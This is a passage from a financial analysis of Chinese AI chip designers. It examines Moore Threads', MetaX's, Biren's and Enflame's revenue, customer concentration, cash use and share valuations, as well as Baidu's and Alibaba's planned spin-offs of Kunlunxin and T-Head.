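| Third, 2025 | 83 | −453 | 321 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 721 | −277 | 408 |
| First, 2026 | 738 | 29 | 562 |
| Second, 2026 | 998 | −41 | 762 |
| Third, 2026 | 1,552 | 50 | 1,500 |

Moore Threads returned to a loss in the second quarter of 2026, although its revenue rose by a third. The second-quarter figures here are the half-year figures minus the first-quarter results in TrendForce's *Moore Threads Reportedly Turns Profitable in 1Q26 but Remains Loss-Making in 2025* (2026).

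The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1,774% higher than a year earlier, mostly because revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was so low. Revenue rose 56% from the previous quarter, which is still very fast growth.

Moore Threads had not expected to make a profit until 2027, according to JRJ, but it made a small one over the nine months. That profit was only 1.2% of revenue, so one postponed order could have turned it into a loss. In the third quarter, 20 million of the about 50 million yuan in profit came from the ordinary business.

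### Cards, servers and whole clusters

AI chip designers rarely sell bare chips. MetaX, for example, sells accelerator cards and modules, servers and workstations containing its cards, and complete clusters with storage and network equipment. It buys the other hardware for its servers and clusters from suppliers and charges customers for the whole system, so its revenue includes equipment it did not design.

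Moore Threads also relies on data-centre products, which brought in 97% of its revenue in 2025. Although the company promotes its chips as "full-function" GPUs, its gaming cards, professional graphics cards, small computers and modules for robots together brought in only 26 million yuan. Nearly all its customers were in mainland China.

Moore Threads' gross margin may have fallen partly because it sold more clusters, which include servers and network switches as well as its own cards. A designer can charge much more for its own card than the card costs to make, but it can't mark up a server or switch as much because the customer could buy those elsewhere. The company credited its growth in the first half of 2026 partly to faster sales of its Kuae clusters, and its gross margin fell by 12 percentage points from a year earlier. Higher prices for memory and factory capacity could also have lowered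 the margin.

Large systems also explain much of the unevenness between quarters. A company normally records a sale when it hands the equipment over, so a cluster that took months to prepare can appear in the accounts on a single day. Moore Threads' second-largest customer bought 397 million yuan of products in 2025, almost five times the company's entire third-quarter revenue. If a customer's building or power supply isn't ready in September, the sale moves to the next quarter, sharply changing the growth figures for both.

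Moore Threads sold 73% of its products directly to customers in 2025 and the rest through distributors. Direct sales were six times as large as in 2024, while sales through distributors grew by 60%. Companies usually negotiate big data-centre orders themselves, so this also suggests that a few large projects drove the growth.

### Who are the customers?

Moore Threads' five largest customers accounted for 91.4% of its revenue in 2025. The annual report doesn't name them, but it describes the first and third as long-standing partners and gives the sums that the other three spent:

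| Customer | Purchases in 2025 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 397–463 million yuan | 26–31% |
| Second | 397 million yuan | 26% |
| Third | 191–256 million yuan | 13–17% |
| Fourth | 191 million yuan | 13% |
| Fifth | 133 million yuan | 9% |

(The two ranges follow from the total. The largest and third-largest customers together spent 654 million yuan, the largest must have spent at least as much as the second, and the third at least as much as the fourth.)

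Moore Threads' second-, fourth- and fifth-largest customers were new to its top five, and together they brought in 48% of revenue. This shows the company can win large new buyers, but it also has to keep finding them, because a customer that has just filled a data centre may not need another for some time. Buyers that add chips every year, such as cloud companies, would make its revenue more predictable.

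MetaX's customers include public computing platforms, telecoms operators and commercial AI data centres. Biren says that data centres, leading internet companies and AI model developers use its chips. Some of these buyers depend on government money or follow official purchasing rules, so the companies' sales depend on policy as well as on the quality of their chips.

Enflame depends on one customer to an extreme degree. Tencent, which is also a large shareholder, accounted for 38% of its revenue in 2024, according to Enflame's prospectus, including sales to companies that build servers for Tencent. The share rose to 83.8% in 2025. If both percentages count these sales in the same way, then:

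| Enflame's revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From Tencent | About 270 million yuan | About 830 million yuan |
| From everyone else | About 450 million yuan | About 160 million yuan |

All of Enflame's growth therefore came from Tencent, while sales to other customers fell by almost two-thirds. Tencent runs some of the largest AI services in China and can test a chip thoroughly, so its orders are good evidence that Enflame's products work, but weaker evidence that they can compete for buyers who own no shares in Enflame. As a shareholder, Tencent also gains when its orders make Enflame look more successful, which is why stock exchanges require companies to disclose sales to related parties.

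Moore Threads reported no related-party sales among its five largest customers. However, related parties were among its five largest suppliers and accounted for 478 million yuan, or 22% of its purchases, in 2025.

Cambricon shows that a chip designer can grow quickly while depending on one buyer. A single customer provided 79% of its revenue in 2024, and its total revenue in 2025 was more than five times as large. Cambricon could grow this way because its main customers kept buying. Enflame likewise needs Tencent to keep buying its chips, which is less certain if Tencent can buy more Nvidia chips again.

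### How MetaX earned 612 million yuan and then almost nothing

MetaX's chip business had its best quarter ever in the third quarter of 2026, even though the company's profit for the quarter was only 27 million yuan. MetaX reported a profit of 612 million yuan for the first half of the year and 639 million for the first nine months.

Chinese listed companies must publish a second profit figure that excludes one-off items, such as certain subsidies and gains or losses on investments. On this measure, MetaX lost money in the first half and made 308 million yuan in the third quarter:

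| | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before one-off items | −49 | 308 | 259 |
| One-off items, after tax | 661 | −281 | 380 |
| Net profit | 612 | 27 | 639 |

The one-off items were mostly changes in the value of financial assets, on which MetaX gained 926 million yuan in the first half. It also received 9 million in subsidies, lost about 52 million on other items, and deducted 222 million for tax. That leaves the 661 million in the table.

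MetaX's financial assets lost 383 million yuan in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *财报揭秘室｜沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). This turned what would have been a pre-tax profit into a loss of 71 million yuan. MetaX still reported a small profit after tax, probably because it cancelled some of the tax it had set aside on the earlier gains.

MetaX attributed its nine-month profit to higher revenue and to much larger investments in companies in its supply chain, according to 每日经济新闻's *沐曦股份：预计2026年前三季度净利润5.87亿元至7.17亿元，同比扭亏为盈* (2026). A company with such investments often has to revalue them every quarter and count the change as profit or loss, even if it sells none of them. MetaX's reported profit therefore depends partly on other companies' share prices. These investments may help it secure supplies, but the gains are not evidence of demand for its GPUs.

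Profit before one-off items is a better guide to the business, and it has improved quickly. On this measure, MetaX lost about 103 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, then earned 54 million in the second and 308 million in the third. Revenue nearly doubled from the second quarter to the third. Because sales are so uneven, one very good quarter doesn't show what MetaX can earn in a normal year.

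### Biren's smaller loss and Iluvatar CoreX's profit

Biren's loss shrank by 76% in the first half of 2026, from about 1.6 billion yuan to 377 million. The chip business can account for at most 0.9 billion of that 1.2 billion yuan improvement. Revenue grew by about 1.1 billion and research spending by about 230 million, which leaves about 0.9 billion even if the additional chips cost nothing to make.

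Much of the rest probably comes from the debt that Biren had to record until its IPO because some investors could make it buy back their shares. Each increase in the value of that debt added to the reported loss without costing any cash. Biren's earlier losses therefore made the business look worse than it was, and the sudden improvement makes its progress look faster than it is.

Iluvatar CoreX's profit is also hard to explain from sales alone. In the first half, it spent 559 million yuan on research and reported a profit of 106 million. To cover both from sales, it would have needed a gross profit of 665 million yuan, or 70% of its revenue, before paying for sales staff or administration. Its gross margin in 2024 was 49%. Unless the margin rose by more than 20 percentage points, the profit must include other income or leave out some costs.

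Iluvatar CoreX's profit of 106 million yuan may plausibly be an "adjusted" result. Companies listed in Hong Kong often publish such figures, which exclude employees' pay in shares and changes in the value of investors' rights. Yicai Global compares the profit with a loss of 300 million yuan a year earlier, but the company's prospectus gives a loss of 609 million for that period. If the profit is adjusted, it isn't comparable with the net results of the Shanghai companies.

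### Unpaid bills, stocks and advance payments

A chip designer can report a profit and still run short of cash, because it pays suppliers long before customers pay it. In the first nine months of 2026, MetaX collected 2.67 billion yuan from customers but paid 2.59 billion for goods and services and 840 million to its staff. Overall, its operations used 1.34 billion yuan more cash than they brought in.

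At the end of September, customers owed MetaX 1.42 billion yuan, twice as much as in January. 凤凰网 points out that this was half of MetaX's revenue for the nine months. The amount seems less alarming given that 1.5 billion yuan of sales came in the third quarter, so many of those customers would have had only a few weeks to pay. MetaX set aside 38 million yuan for bills that customers may never pay.

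MetaX had paid suppliers a larger sum, 2.31 billion yuan, for goods it had not yet received, up from 834 million in January. Such payments put the company at risk if a supplier fails to deliver or new US rules block an order.

Moore Threads had inventories worth 1.33 billion yuan at the end of 2025, 2.6 times what it had spent making the products it sold that year. It seems to have built them up for orders it expected, although at most companies inventories this large would be a sign of unsold goods. Its production costs rose to 747 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the inventories would last less than 11 months.

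Chips lose value quickly when a better model appears. MetaX wrote down its inventories and unfinished contracts by 69 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, a modest sum so far. The designers are all preparing for rapid growth at the same time. If demand disappoints or Nvidia returns, their write-downs could become much larger.

Hygon has the same problem despite its large profits. Its inventories grew by 39% to 8.9 billion yuan in nine months, according to Ge (2026) in *Chart of the Day*. Its operations used 2.4 billion yuan of cash, after bringing in 2.3 billion a year earlier.

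### How many years does the IPO money cover?

Moore Threads kept 7.58 billion yuan from its IPO. How long this lasts depends heavily on which kind of spending one counts. All the figures below are for 2025, when the company was still making large losses:

| Measure | Amount a year | IPO money would last |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 1.00 billion yuan | 7.6 years |
| Research spending | 1.31 billion yuan | 5.8 years |
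| Cash used by operations | 2.96 billion yuan | 2.6 years |

The last measure is the most useful, because suppliers and employees want cash. It is also much larger than the loss. The balance sheet shows where most of the difference went:

| Moore Threads in 2025 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Net loss | 1,001 |
| Increase in advance payments to suppliers | + 1,215 |
| Increase in inventories | + 685 |
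| Increase in customers' unpaid bills | + 356 |
| Decrease in customers' advance payments | + 151 |
| Employees' pay in shares, which uses no cash | − 353 |
| Estimated cash used | 3,055 |

The estimate is within 4% of the actual figure of 2,956 million. Moore Threads also spent roughly 600 million yuan on equipment and other long-term investments. If that spending is included, the IPO money would last about 2.1 years.

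Moore Threads would use far less cash if it stopped growing. Its operations would have used about 550 million yuan in 2025 without the increases in inventories, unpaid customer bills and advance payments to suppliers, and the fall in customers' advance payments. At that rate, the IPO money would last almost 14 years, so the IPO mainly pays for expansion.

Moore Threads also had little money of its own before it listed. At the end of 2025 it held 10.73 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments, and owed about 2.94 billion in loans. Subtracting the loans and the IPO money leaves only about 200 million yuan. The company could have borrowed more or sold shares privately, but it could hardly have kept expanding at this speed on its own money.

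MetaX netted 3.90 billion yuan from its IPO. Its operations would use that up in 2.2 years if they kept using cash at the average rate of the first nine months of 2026. But almost all of the cash used in those nine months was spent in the first half, and operations used only 41 million yuan in the third quarter.

MetaX's plans suggest it will need more cash for suppliers. In October it proposed a share plan for 876 employees, who would receive full awards only if revenue reaches 6 billion yuan in 2027 and a total of 30 billion from 2027 to 2029. If advance payments to suppliers stay at the same proportion of annual revenue, they would have to rise by about 1.4 billion yuan by 2027. MetaX can afford this, as it had 7.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The revenue target for 2028 and 2029 averages 12 billion yuan a year, which would require much larger advance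 payments.

Enflame's position is harder to judge from its profit and loss alone. It raised 6.12 billion yuan before costs, enough to cover about six years of losses at its nine-month pace of about 1 billion yuan a year. But if its operations use three times as much cash as it loses, as Moore Threads' did in 2025, the money would last only about two years.

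## Why are Alibaba and Baidu listing their chip units separately?

Alibaba and Baidu expect separate listings to show investors what their chip units are worth, let the units raise their own capital and help them win customers. Both companies intend to keep control of their units, which makes the units less attractive to customers that compete with the parent companies. By early December 2026, neither Baidu's Kunlunxin nor Alibaba's T-Head had listed or published a prospectus, so most figures about them come from executives, analysts and unnamed sources.

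### From a Baidu side project to a $50 billion target

Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, grew out of a team that began developing accelerators in 2011 to make web search cheaper to run, according to 深蓝财经's *10年砸1800亿，百度终于养出一个比自己还贵的“儿子”* (2026). One Baidu employee told Caijing magazine that the unit was rather marginal in its early days. 伯虎财经's *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (2026) quotes Baidu's co-founder, Robin Li, as saying that a chip from another company cost $10,000, while Baidu could make its own for 20,000 yuan, or about 70% less.

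Baidu showed its first Kunlun chip in 2018 and began mass production in 2020. It turned its chip unit into a separate company in April 2021, when outside investors valued it at 13 billion yuan. In a July 2025 funding round, investors valued it at 21 billion yuan, only 62% more after four years of rapid growth in AI.

When Reuters reported in December 2025 that Kunlunxin was planning an IPO, Baidu (2025) replied that it was only assessing a spin-off. Less than four weeks later, on 1 January 2026, Kunlunxin filed confidentially in Hong Kong. Baidu published *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin on the Main Board* the next day. In May, Kunlunxin also registered for pre-listing coaching for Shanghai's STAR Market, according to the technology site DoNews, so it may list in both cities.

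The Information reported on 28 June that Kunlunxin was seeking a valuation of US$50 billion in its Hong Kong IPO. The report cited two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which converts the sum to Singapore dollars. The target was about 16 times Kunlunxin's July 2025 valuation. In May, DoNews had mentioned a possible valuation of HK$50 billion, or about US$6.4 billion. Either the target rose nearly eightfold in seven weeks or one of the two reports has the wrong currency.

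Baidu executives told analysts on 18 August that the listing was still in progress, Yicai reported. Hong Kong listing applications lapse after six months, so Kunlunxin has presumably renewed its application. In mid-November, Baidu expected Kunlunxin's next chip, the M100, to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

### Alibaba's later start

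Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging the chip group of its research institute, DAMO Academy, with C-Sky Microsystems, a chip designer it had bought that year. It announced its first AI accelerators in 2019 and rented them out through its cloud service, according to 3dtested's *Alibaba plans IPO for chip arm T-Head*.

Alibaba decided on 22 January 2026 to support a separate listing for its chip unit, T-Head, according to unnamed people cited in *Alibaba clears public listing plan for chip unit T-Head* (Cheng). In June T-Head's registered capital rose from 300 million yuan to 1 billion, the first increase in more than three years (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*). T-Head also became a joint-stock company, as mainland law requires before a company can sell shares to the public.

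T-Head filed its Hong Kong listing application on 11 September, after the exchange confirmed that Alibaba could go ahead with the spin-off. Alibaba disclosed the filing on 10 November. It had not yet decided how many shares T-Head would sell or how far its own stake would fall, but it expected to keep control, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026).

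Both listings still depend on the exchange's listing committee, a completed filing with the CSRC, and final decisions by each parent and its chip unit. Alibaba has called off spin-offs before. In November 2023 it abandoned a plan to spin off its whole cloud business because of US chip controls, and its shares fell sharply (Lim, 2023, *A series of bad news stories—including an abandoned cloud spin-off plan*). Four months later it withdrew an IPO of its logistics arm, Cainiao.

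### What is known about their sales

Neither parent's exchange announcement contains a revenue, profit or shipment figure for the chip unit. The available numbers come from less formal sources:

| | Kunlunxin | T-Head |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's stake | 57.67% (press report, May 2026) | 100% (exchange announcement) |
| Revenue in 2024 | Over 1 billion yuan (press reports) | – |
| Latest annual revenue | Over 2 billion yuan in 2025 (press reports) | Over 10 billion yuan (not in the exchange announcement) |
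| Chips shipped in 2025 | About 116,000 (IDC) | About 265,000 (IDC) |
| Chips shipped in total | – | 560,000 by April 2026 (Alibaba) |
| Main buyer | Baidu (Reuters) | Probably Alibaba Cloud |
| Outside users | Tencent (unnamed source); finance, energy and manufacturing companies (executives) | Over 400 companies, through Alibaba Cloud (chief executive) |

Kunlunxin's revenue and chip figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue of 2 billion yuan from 116,000 chips would mean about 17,000 yuan per chip, less than Robin Li's estimate of what an earlier chip cost to make. The same calculation for T-Head gives about 38,000 yuan. Kunlunxin may have sold its chips at very low prices, or the revenue figure may leave out some of the chips it supplied to Baidu. The revenue figure also dates from mid-December 2025, before the year's accounts were complete.

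Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud serve outside clients, Yicai Global reported. This is good evidence that the chips can run other companies' programs, but little evidence that T-Head is independent, because those clients rent computing power from Alibaba Cloud and may not care whose chips they use. T-Head's own customer is therefore still Alibaba, which could provide nearly all of its revenue.

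There is more evidence that Kunlunxin sells directly to outside customers. In August 2025 it won orders on the scale of a billion yuan in a purchase of AI inference servers by China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, according to 深蓝财经. Baidu's executives said in August 2026 that Kunlunxin had delivered several clusters of at least 10,000 P800 chips since the start of 2025, but did not say how many of these went to Baidu. Reuters reported in June that Baidu was still the main buyer, although outside sales had grown over the previous two years.

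A prospectus would settle most of this, because it must show audited revenue and sales to the parent.

### Would a separate listing reveal the units' value?

Alibaba and Baidu both argue that a separate listing would let investors judge the chip unit separately from the rest of the group. Today, investors can only buy into T-Head, Alibaba's AI chip designer, by buying shares in all of Alibaba, including its online shops. Baidu adds that a listing would make Kunlunxin's operations and finances more transparent and its managers more accountable for its results.

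This argument holds even if the parents keep control, because listing a tenth of the shares is enough to produce a market price and regular accounts. But that price also has to raise the value of the parent's shares, and investors often value a holding company at less than the sum of its parts, partly because its shareholders can't force it to sell those parts.

Baidu provides a striking example. At the end of June, the stock market valued the whole of Baidu at about $38 billion, less than the reported target for its subsidiary. If Kunlunxin were worth $50 billion, Baidu's stake would be worth:

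57.67% × 50 = $28.8 billion

Baidu also held 276.6 billion yuan ($41 billion) of cash and investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Together these come to about $70 billion, almost twice Baidu's market value, before counting its search engine, cloud service or driverless taxis. Baidu's debts explain some of the difference. The remaining gap suggests investors doubted the $50 billion figure or did not expect to benefit fully from it.

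Investors' reaction to the report suggests the same. Baidu's Hong Kong shares rose 11% over the last two trading days of June, adding about $3.8 billion to the company's value. The target implied that Baidu's stake had gained about $27 billion since July 2025. Investors had known of the spin-off since January and had probably priced in part of this gain, but not most of it.

Investors have reason to be cautious about the target valuation for Kunlunxin of about 340 billion yuan, which is up to 170 times its reported revenue for 2025. Moore Threads listed at about 122 times its previous year's revenue, and Enflame at 62 times.

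### Do the units need the money?

The parents also argue that a listed unit could sell shares and borrow in its own name, leaving the parent's money for other uses. But both parents can raise far more than most chip designers. In August 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced a sale of HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of its own new shares, with all the proceeds to go into AI. That is 2.7 times what the five recent chip IPOs raised together, and Alibaba could have paid for T-Head's growth from this sale alone.

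Baidu has a stronger case for raising outside money. Its revenue fell by 1% in the third quarter, and its operations brought in only 2.8 billion yuan of cash. It is also buying back shares and plans to announce its first dividend by the end of 2026. Selling new shares equal to 10% of Kunlunxin at the reported target valuation would raise around $5 billion, or 12 times that quarter's cash flow. Moore Threads' accounts show how much cash a growing chip designer can tie up in inventory and advance payments, so Kunlunxin could well use up cash that Baidu wants for other things.

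Keeping control limits how much Kunlunxin can raise. Baidu expects it to remain a subsidiary after the IPO. If Baidu's stake is 57.67% and Kunlunxin sells only new shares, the largest sale that leaves Baidu with half is:

1 − (50 ÷ 57.67) = 13.3% of the enlarged company

Baidu could hold one ordinary IPO of Kunlunxin and stay within this limit, but selling 10% in Hong Kong and another 10% in Shanghai would reduce its stake to 46.7%. It could still control Kunlunxin with less than half of the shares, for instance through an agreement with other shareholders, but that control would be less secure. Alibaba owns all of T-Head, so it could sell a much larger share before reaching the limit.

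Kunlunxin has completed six funding rounds, and a listing would also give its outside investors a place to sell their shares. Neither parent gives this as a reason, and it can't apply to T-Head, which has no outside shareholders.

### Selling to the parent's rivals

Tencent and ByteDance compete with Alibaba and Baidu in cloud computing and AI models. When they buy chips from a rival's subsidiary, the rival gets part of the profit and learns how much computing power they plan to add. They also come to depend on the rival for spare parts and later generations of chips. In their exchange announcements, Alibaba and Baidu say only that a listing would raise the unit's profile with customers, suppliers and partners and strengthen its negotiating position, without directly mentioning this problem.

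A listing would change the ownership little. If Baidu's stake fell from 57.67% to 51.9% after a 10% share sale, Baidu's shareholders would still be entitled to more than half of the profit on every chip Tencent bought. Baidu would also keep enough votes to choose most of the directors.

Rivals worry more about supply than about profit. Baidu's executives warned in August that chip supply might remain tight in the short term, and Baidu's revenue from renting out GPUs nearly tripled in the third quarter. While chips are limited, each one Kunlunxin sells to Tencent leaves Baidu's cloud with one fewer to rent out. A rival would want a contract guaranteeing its deliveries, which Kunlunxin could sign without listing.

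A listing would still help a little, because outside customers could see how many chips went to Baidu and on what terms. Hong Kong treats sales between a listed company and its controlling shareholder as "connected transactions". Large, regular ones normally need annual limits, a yearly review by independent directors and a vote that excludes the parent, although the exchange often waives the vote for the first few years after an IPO.

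These rules mainly protect the unit's other shareholders. If Kunlunxin charged Baidu 100 yuan less for chips, Baidu would save 100 yuan but, with its 57.67% stake, would bear only about 58 yuan of Kunlunxin's lost pre-tax profit. The other shareholders would bear the remaining 42 yuan.

Tencent already buys Kunlunxin chips, according to one of Reuters' sources, and ByteDance was considering them in June. So Baidu's ownership has not put off every competitor, at least while Nvidia's chips are so hard to get. If supply improves, Tencent can turn to Enflame, in which it owns a large stake. Kunlunxin would then have to win orders on price and performance, and its listing would make little difference.

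### How Hong Kong's rules protect the parent's shareholders

A spin-off can harm the parent's shareholders by moving a valuable business out of their reach or selling part of it too cheaply. To guard against this, Practice Note 15 of the Hong Kong exchange's listing rules requires the parent to get the exchange's permission before the unit applies to list. The parent must show that the business it keeps could justify a listing on its own, that the two businesses are clearly separate and that the unit's managers can run it independently.

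The exchange compares a spin-off with its parent on measures such as assets, revenue and profit, and the parent's shareholders must approve the spin-off if any ratio reaches 25%. Alibaba expects its highest ratio to be below 5%, so its shareholders will not vote. T-Head's annual revenue is about 1% of Alibaba's.

The parent must also give its shareholders an "assured entitlement" to shares in the unit, either by handing them existing shares or by letting them apply for shares in the IPO ahead of other buyers. Without this entitlement, the parent's shareholders would own a smaller part of the unit after the IPO, and new investors would receive any first-day gain.

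The exchange has waived this requirement for both companies. Many of their shareholders hold American shares, and Baidu and Alibaba argued that offering these shareholders shares in the chip units would require a full public offering in the United States. Alibaba added that it could not hand out its unit's existing shares at the IPO because mainland law imposes a lock-up on them. Alibaba had received the same waiver in March for a property fund that owns a logistics park, though for different legal reasons.

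The arguments about American law are reasonable, but the waiver could be expensive. Suppose Kunlunxin sold $5 billion of shares and they rose 76% on the first day, as Biren's did. The new investors would gain $3.8 billion at the existing owners' expense. Baidu's portion would be about $2.2 billion, or 6% of its market value in June. An assured entitlement would have let Baidu's shareholders recover some of that.

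Baidu also told the exchange that the spin-off was "insignificant" to its shareholders, judged by total assets, revenue and gross profit. That is fair by revenue, since Kunlunxin's 2 billion yuan is about 1.5% of Baidu's 129 billion in 2025, but it looks absurd if Kunlunxin can really be worth more than its parent. Baidu made the argument in January, when the latest funding round had valued the unit at only 21 billion yuan and nobody had reported the $50 billion target.

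Baidu's Hong Kong listing was still secondary at the time, a status that exempts companies from many of the exchange's rules. In July Baidu announced that it would convert the listing to a primary one, alongside its American listing. Its shareholders will then have more of the protections that Alibaba's already have.

### The reported chip-purchase condition

The Information also reported in June that Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they planned to buy. Caijing quoted an unnamed person as saying that an investor who wanted 10 million yuan of shares had to buy 70 million yuan of chips. According to 超聚焦's *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了* (2026), the request went only to some industrial investors, meaning companies that might use the chips themselves.

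If such investors bought just $500 million of shares, a tenth of a $5 billion IPO, they would also have to buy $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion of chips (10 to 24 billion yuan). That is roughly 5 to 12 times Kunlunxin's reported revenue for 2025. The company probably could not deliver that many chips in a year, so the condition is unlikely to apply to most of the offer.

The arrangement would make it hard to tell how much customers value the chips. An investor who expects the shares to jump can treat the gain as a discount on the hardware:

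| First-day rise in the shares | Gain on 10 million yuan of shares | As a share of 30 million yuan of chips | As a share of 70 million yuan of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, like Iluvatar CoreX | 0.8 million yuan | 3% | 1% |
| 76%, like Biren | 7.6 million yuan | 25% | 11% |
| 425%, like Moore Threads | 42.5 million yuan | 142% | 61% |

In the most extreme case, a customer's gain on the shares would exceed the price of the chips. Kunlunxin would receive the full price and probably report it as revenue. Its existing shareholders, mainly Baidu, would bear the cost of the cheap shares. Investors who saw only the revenue would overestimate what customers were willing to pay for the chips.

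The orders also might not recur. A company that buys chips partly to obtain shares has less reason to buy more chips once it has the shares, and it may have bought earlier than it otherwise would have. This matters more when the valuation is a high multiple of revenue. If investors valued Kunlunxin at 170 times revenue, an extra 100 million yuan of sales would seem to justify another 17 billion yuan of market value, even if the sales happened only once.

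超聚焦 takes a more favourable view. It argues that orders this large could secure Kunlunxin's results for three to five years, and that investors with data centres and AI models are more useful to the company than funds that bring only money. It compares the plan with AMD's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, as it met deployment targets and AMD's share price rose.

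The comparison is useful, but AMD announced its terms publicly and tied the shares to chips that OpenAI installed. Kunlunxin's investors would pay for their shares at the IPO, and the reports don't indicate whether they would have to use the chips. But large technology companies need chips, and some would test Kunlunxin's thoroughly before ordering them in such quantities. Those orders would be real demand, even if the shares made the price more attractive.

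Baidu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report. It is unclear which investors were asked to buy chips, whether any have signed an agreement to do so, and whether Kunlunxin would refuse shares to those who declined. *Baidu subsidiary Kunlunxin seeks US$50B IPO valuation*, by Hess (2026), describes the purchases as a condition of taking part, while Reuters wrote only that investors "have been asked" to buy chips. The condition is plausible but unconfirmed. The prospectus should describe any material agreements with cornerstone investors.

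### Why Google and Amazon keep their chips in-house

Google began using its TPUs in its data centres in 2015. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs the same year and now develops its Trainium accelerators there. Neither company has listed its chip business. Like Alibaba, both use the chips for their own services and rent them to cloud customers.

Keeping a chip team inside the parent has advantages. Engineers can design a chip for the parent's own AI models without negotiating a price or worrying about other shareholders. The parent can also run the chip business at a loss if that makes its cloud service cheaper. A listed unit would have to justify the losses to its own investors and publish information about its sales and suppliers. Details about a Chinese designer's suppliers could also help US officials enforce export controls.

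Google and Amazon have also attracted a major AI developer without spinning off their chip units. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, uses both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It is not a fully independent customer, since Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in it. With Kunlunxin, the customer would instead invest in the chip designer.

The American parent companies have less to gain from a listing. They can pay for chip development themselves, and they are worth trillions of dollars, so the share price of even a very successful chip unit would matter less to them. Baidu is worth far less, so a high price for Kunlunxin could change how investors see the whole group. Mainland and Hong Kong investors have also paid unusually high prices for AI chip designers, which gives a parent a reason to sell some shares in its chip unit while prices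 remain high.

Alibaba resembles Google and Amazon more closely than Baidu does. It can fund T-Head itself, has no outside shareholders in the unit to satisfy, and already reaches outside users through its cloud. Yicai Global describes the combination of chips, cloud and AI models as central to Alibaba's strategy, which is a reason to keep control of T-Head and also a reason not to list it at all. Alibaba's strongest reason to list T-Head is probably the price investors might pay for the shares.

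## What do the share prices assume, and why have they fallen?

Moore Threads' shares closed at 272.57 yuan on 4 December 2026, 55% below their first-day close but still more than twice the offer price. To justify that closing price, the company would need roughly 27 billion yuan of revenue in 2030, nearly seven times its revenue in the latest twelve months. Its shares fell most sharply in September, when the first lock-up ended. Doubts about AI spending hurt the whole sector in October, and new US restrictions hit several chip designers in November.

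### Prices since listing

| | Offer price | First-day close | High | Recent price | Against offer price | Against first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 114.28 yuan | 600.50 | 941.08 (December 2025) | 272.57 (4 December) | +139% | −55% |
| MetaX | 104.66 yuan | 829.90 | 1,033 (July 2026) | Below 478 (25 November) | Below +357% | At least −42% |
| Biren | HK$19.60 | About 34.50 | 70.75 (June 2026) | 14.08 (25 November) | −28% | −59% |
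| Iluvatar CoreX | HK$48.20 | 52.27 | At least 178 (July 2026) | About 42 (25 November) | −14% | −20% |
| Enflame | 142.18 yuan | 397 | Over 560 (12 November 2026) | About 556 (12 November) | +291% | +40% |

The table divides Iluvatar CoreX's early prices by three because the company gave shareholders two new shares for each one they held in September, as 天数智芯's *(1)建议进行资本化发行(2)建议更改注册资本及修改公司章程及(3)暂停办理股份过户登记手续* (2026) had proposed. This tripled the number of shares and cut the value of each to a third. Without the adjustment, a November price of HK$50 would look like a loss of two-thirds from the original offer price of HK$144.60, when it was actually a small gain.

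Moore Threads peaked on its fifth day of trading, according to Yicai, the last day before the 20% daily price limit applied. The others peaked much later. MetaX reached its high on 13 July (魏, 2026, *沐曦股份下周解禁68亿，机构大幅浮盈，会否重演摩尔线程解禁日表现？*). Its recent price in the table is an upper bound, because the stock closed at about 478 yuan on 16 September, based on figures in 郑 (2026, *沐曦股份迎限售股解禁压力测试，盘中一度涨超5%*), and fell to a record low in November.

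Biren's shares peaked on 25 June, according to 中国经济网's *壁仞科技港股创新低 共募167亿港元市值4个月蒸发1383亿* (2026). Five months later they had fallen to a fifth of that price, which was below the IPO price. Enflame is the only one of the five whose latest price is above its first-day close.

### Market value and the price-to-sales ratio

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its total number of shares, including those that holders can't sell yet. Investors often compare market value with annual profit. Most of these companies have little or no profit, so investors instead use the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by a year's revenue.

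Moore Threads has 470 million shares. At its first-day close:

600.50 × 470 million = 282 billion yuan

282 ÷ 0.438 = 644 times its 2024 revenue

Revenue was already growing fast, so the 2024 figure exaggerates. Measured against revenue for 2025, which was almost over, the ratio was 187. At the price of 4 December 2026, given by 张 (2026), in *利好！超500亿元限售股解禁前夕，千亿国产GPU龙头，重要公告*, the company was worth 128 billion yuan:

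128 ÷ 4.01 = 32 times its revenue for the year to September 2026

The ratio of market value to annual revenue fell from 187 to 32 only partly because the share price fell. Market value dropped by 55%, while annual revenue grew 2.7-fold.

| | Market value, billion yuan | Annual revenue, billion yuan | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads, 4 December | 128 | 4.0 | 32 |
| MetaX, 25 November | Below 191 | 3.2 | Below 59 |
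| Biren, 25 November | 33 | 2.2 | 15 |
| Iluvatar CoreX, 25 November | 29 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Enflame, 12 November | 239 | 2.8 | 86 |
| Cambricon, 12 November | 631 | 11.4 | 55 |

(Revenue is for the latest twelve months reported, except for Iluvatar CoreX, where it is twice the revenue of the first half of 2026. Hong Kong values are converted at 0.86 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar.)

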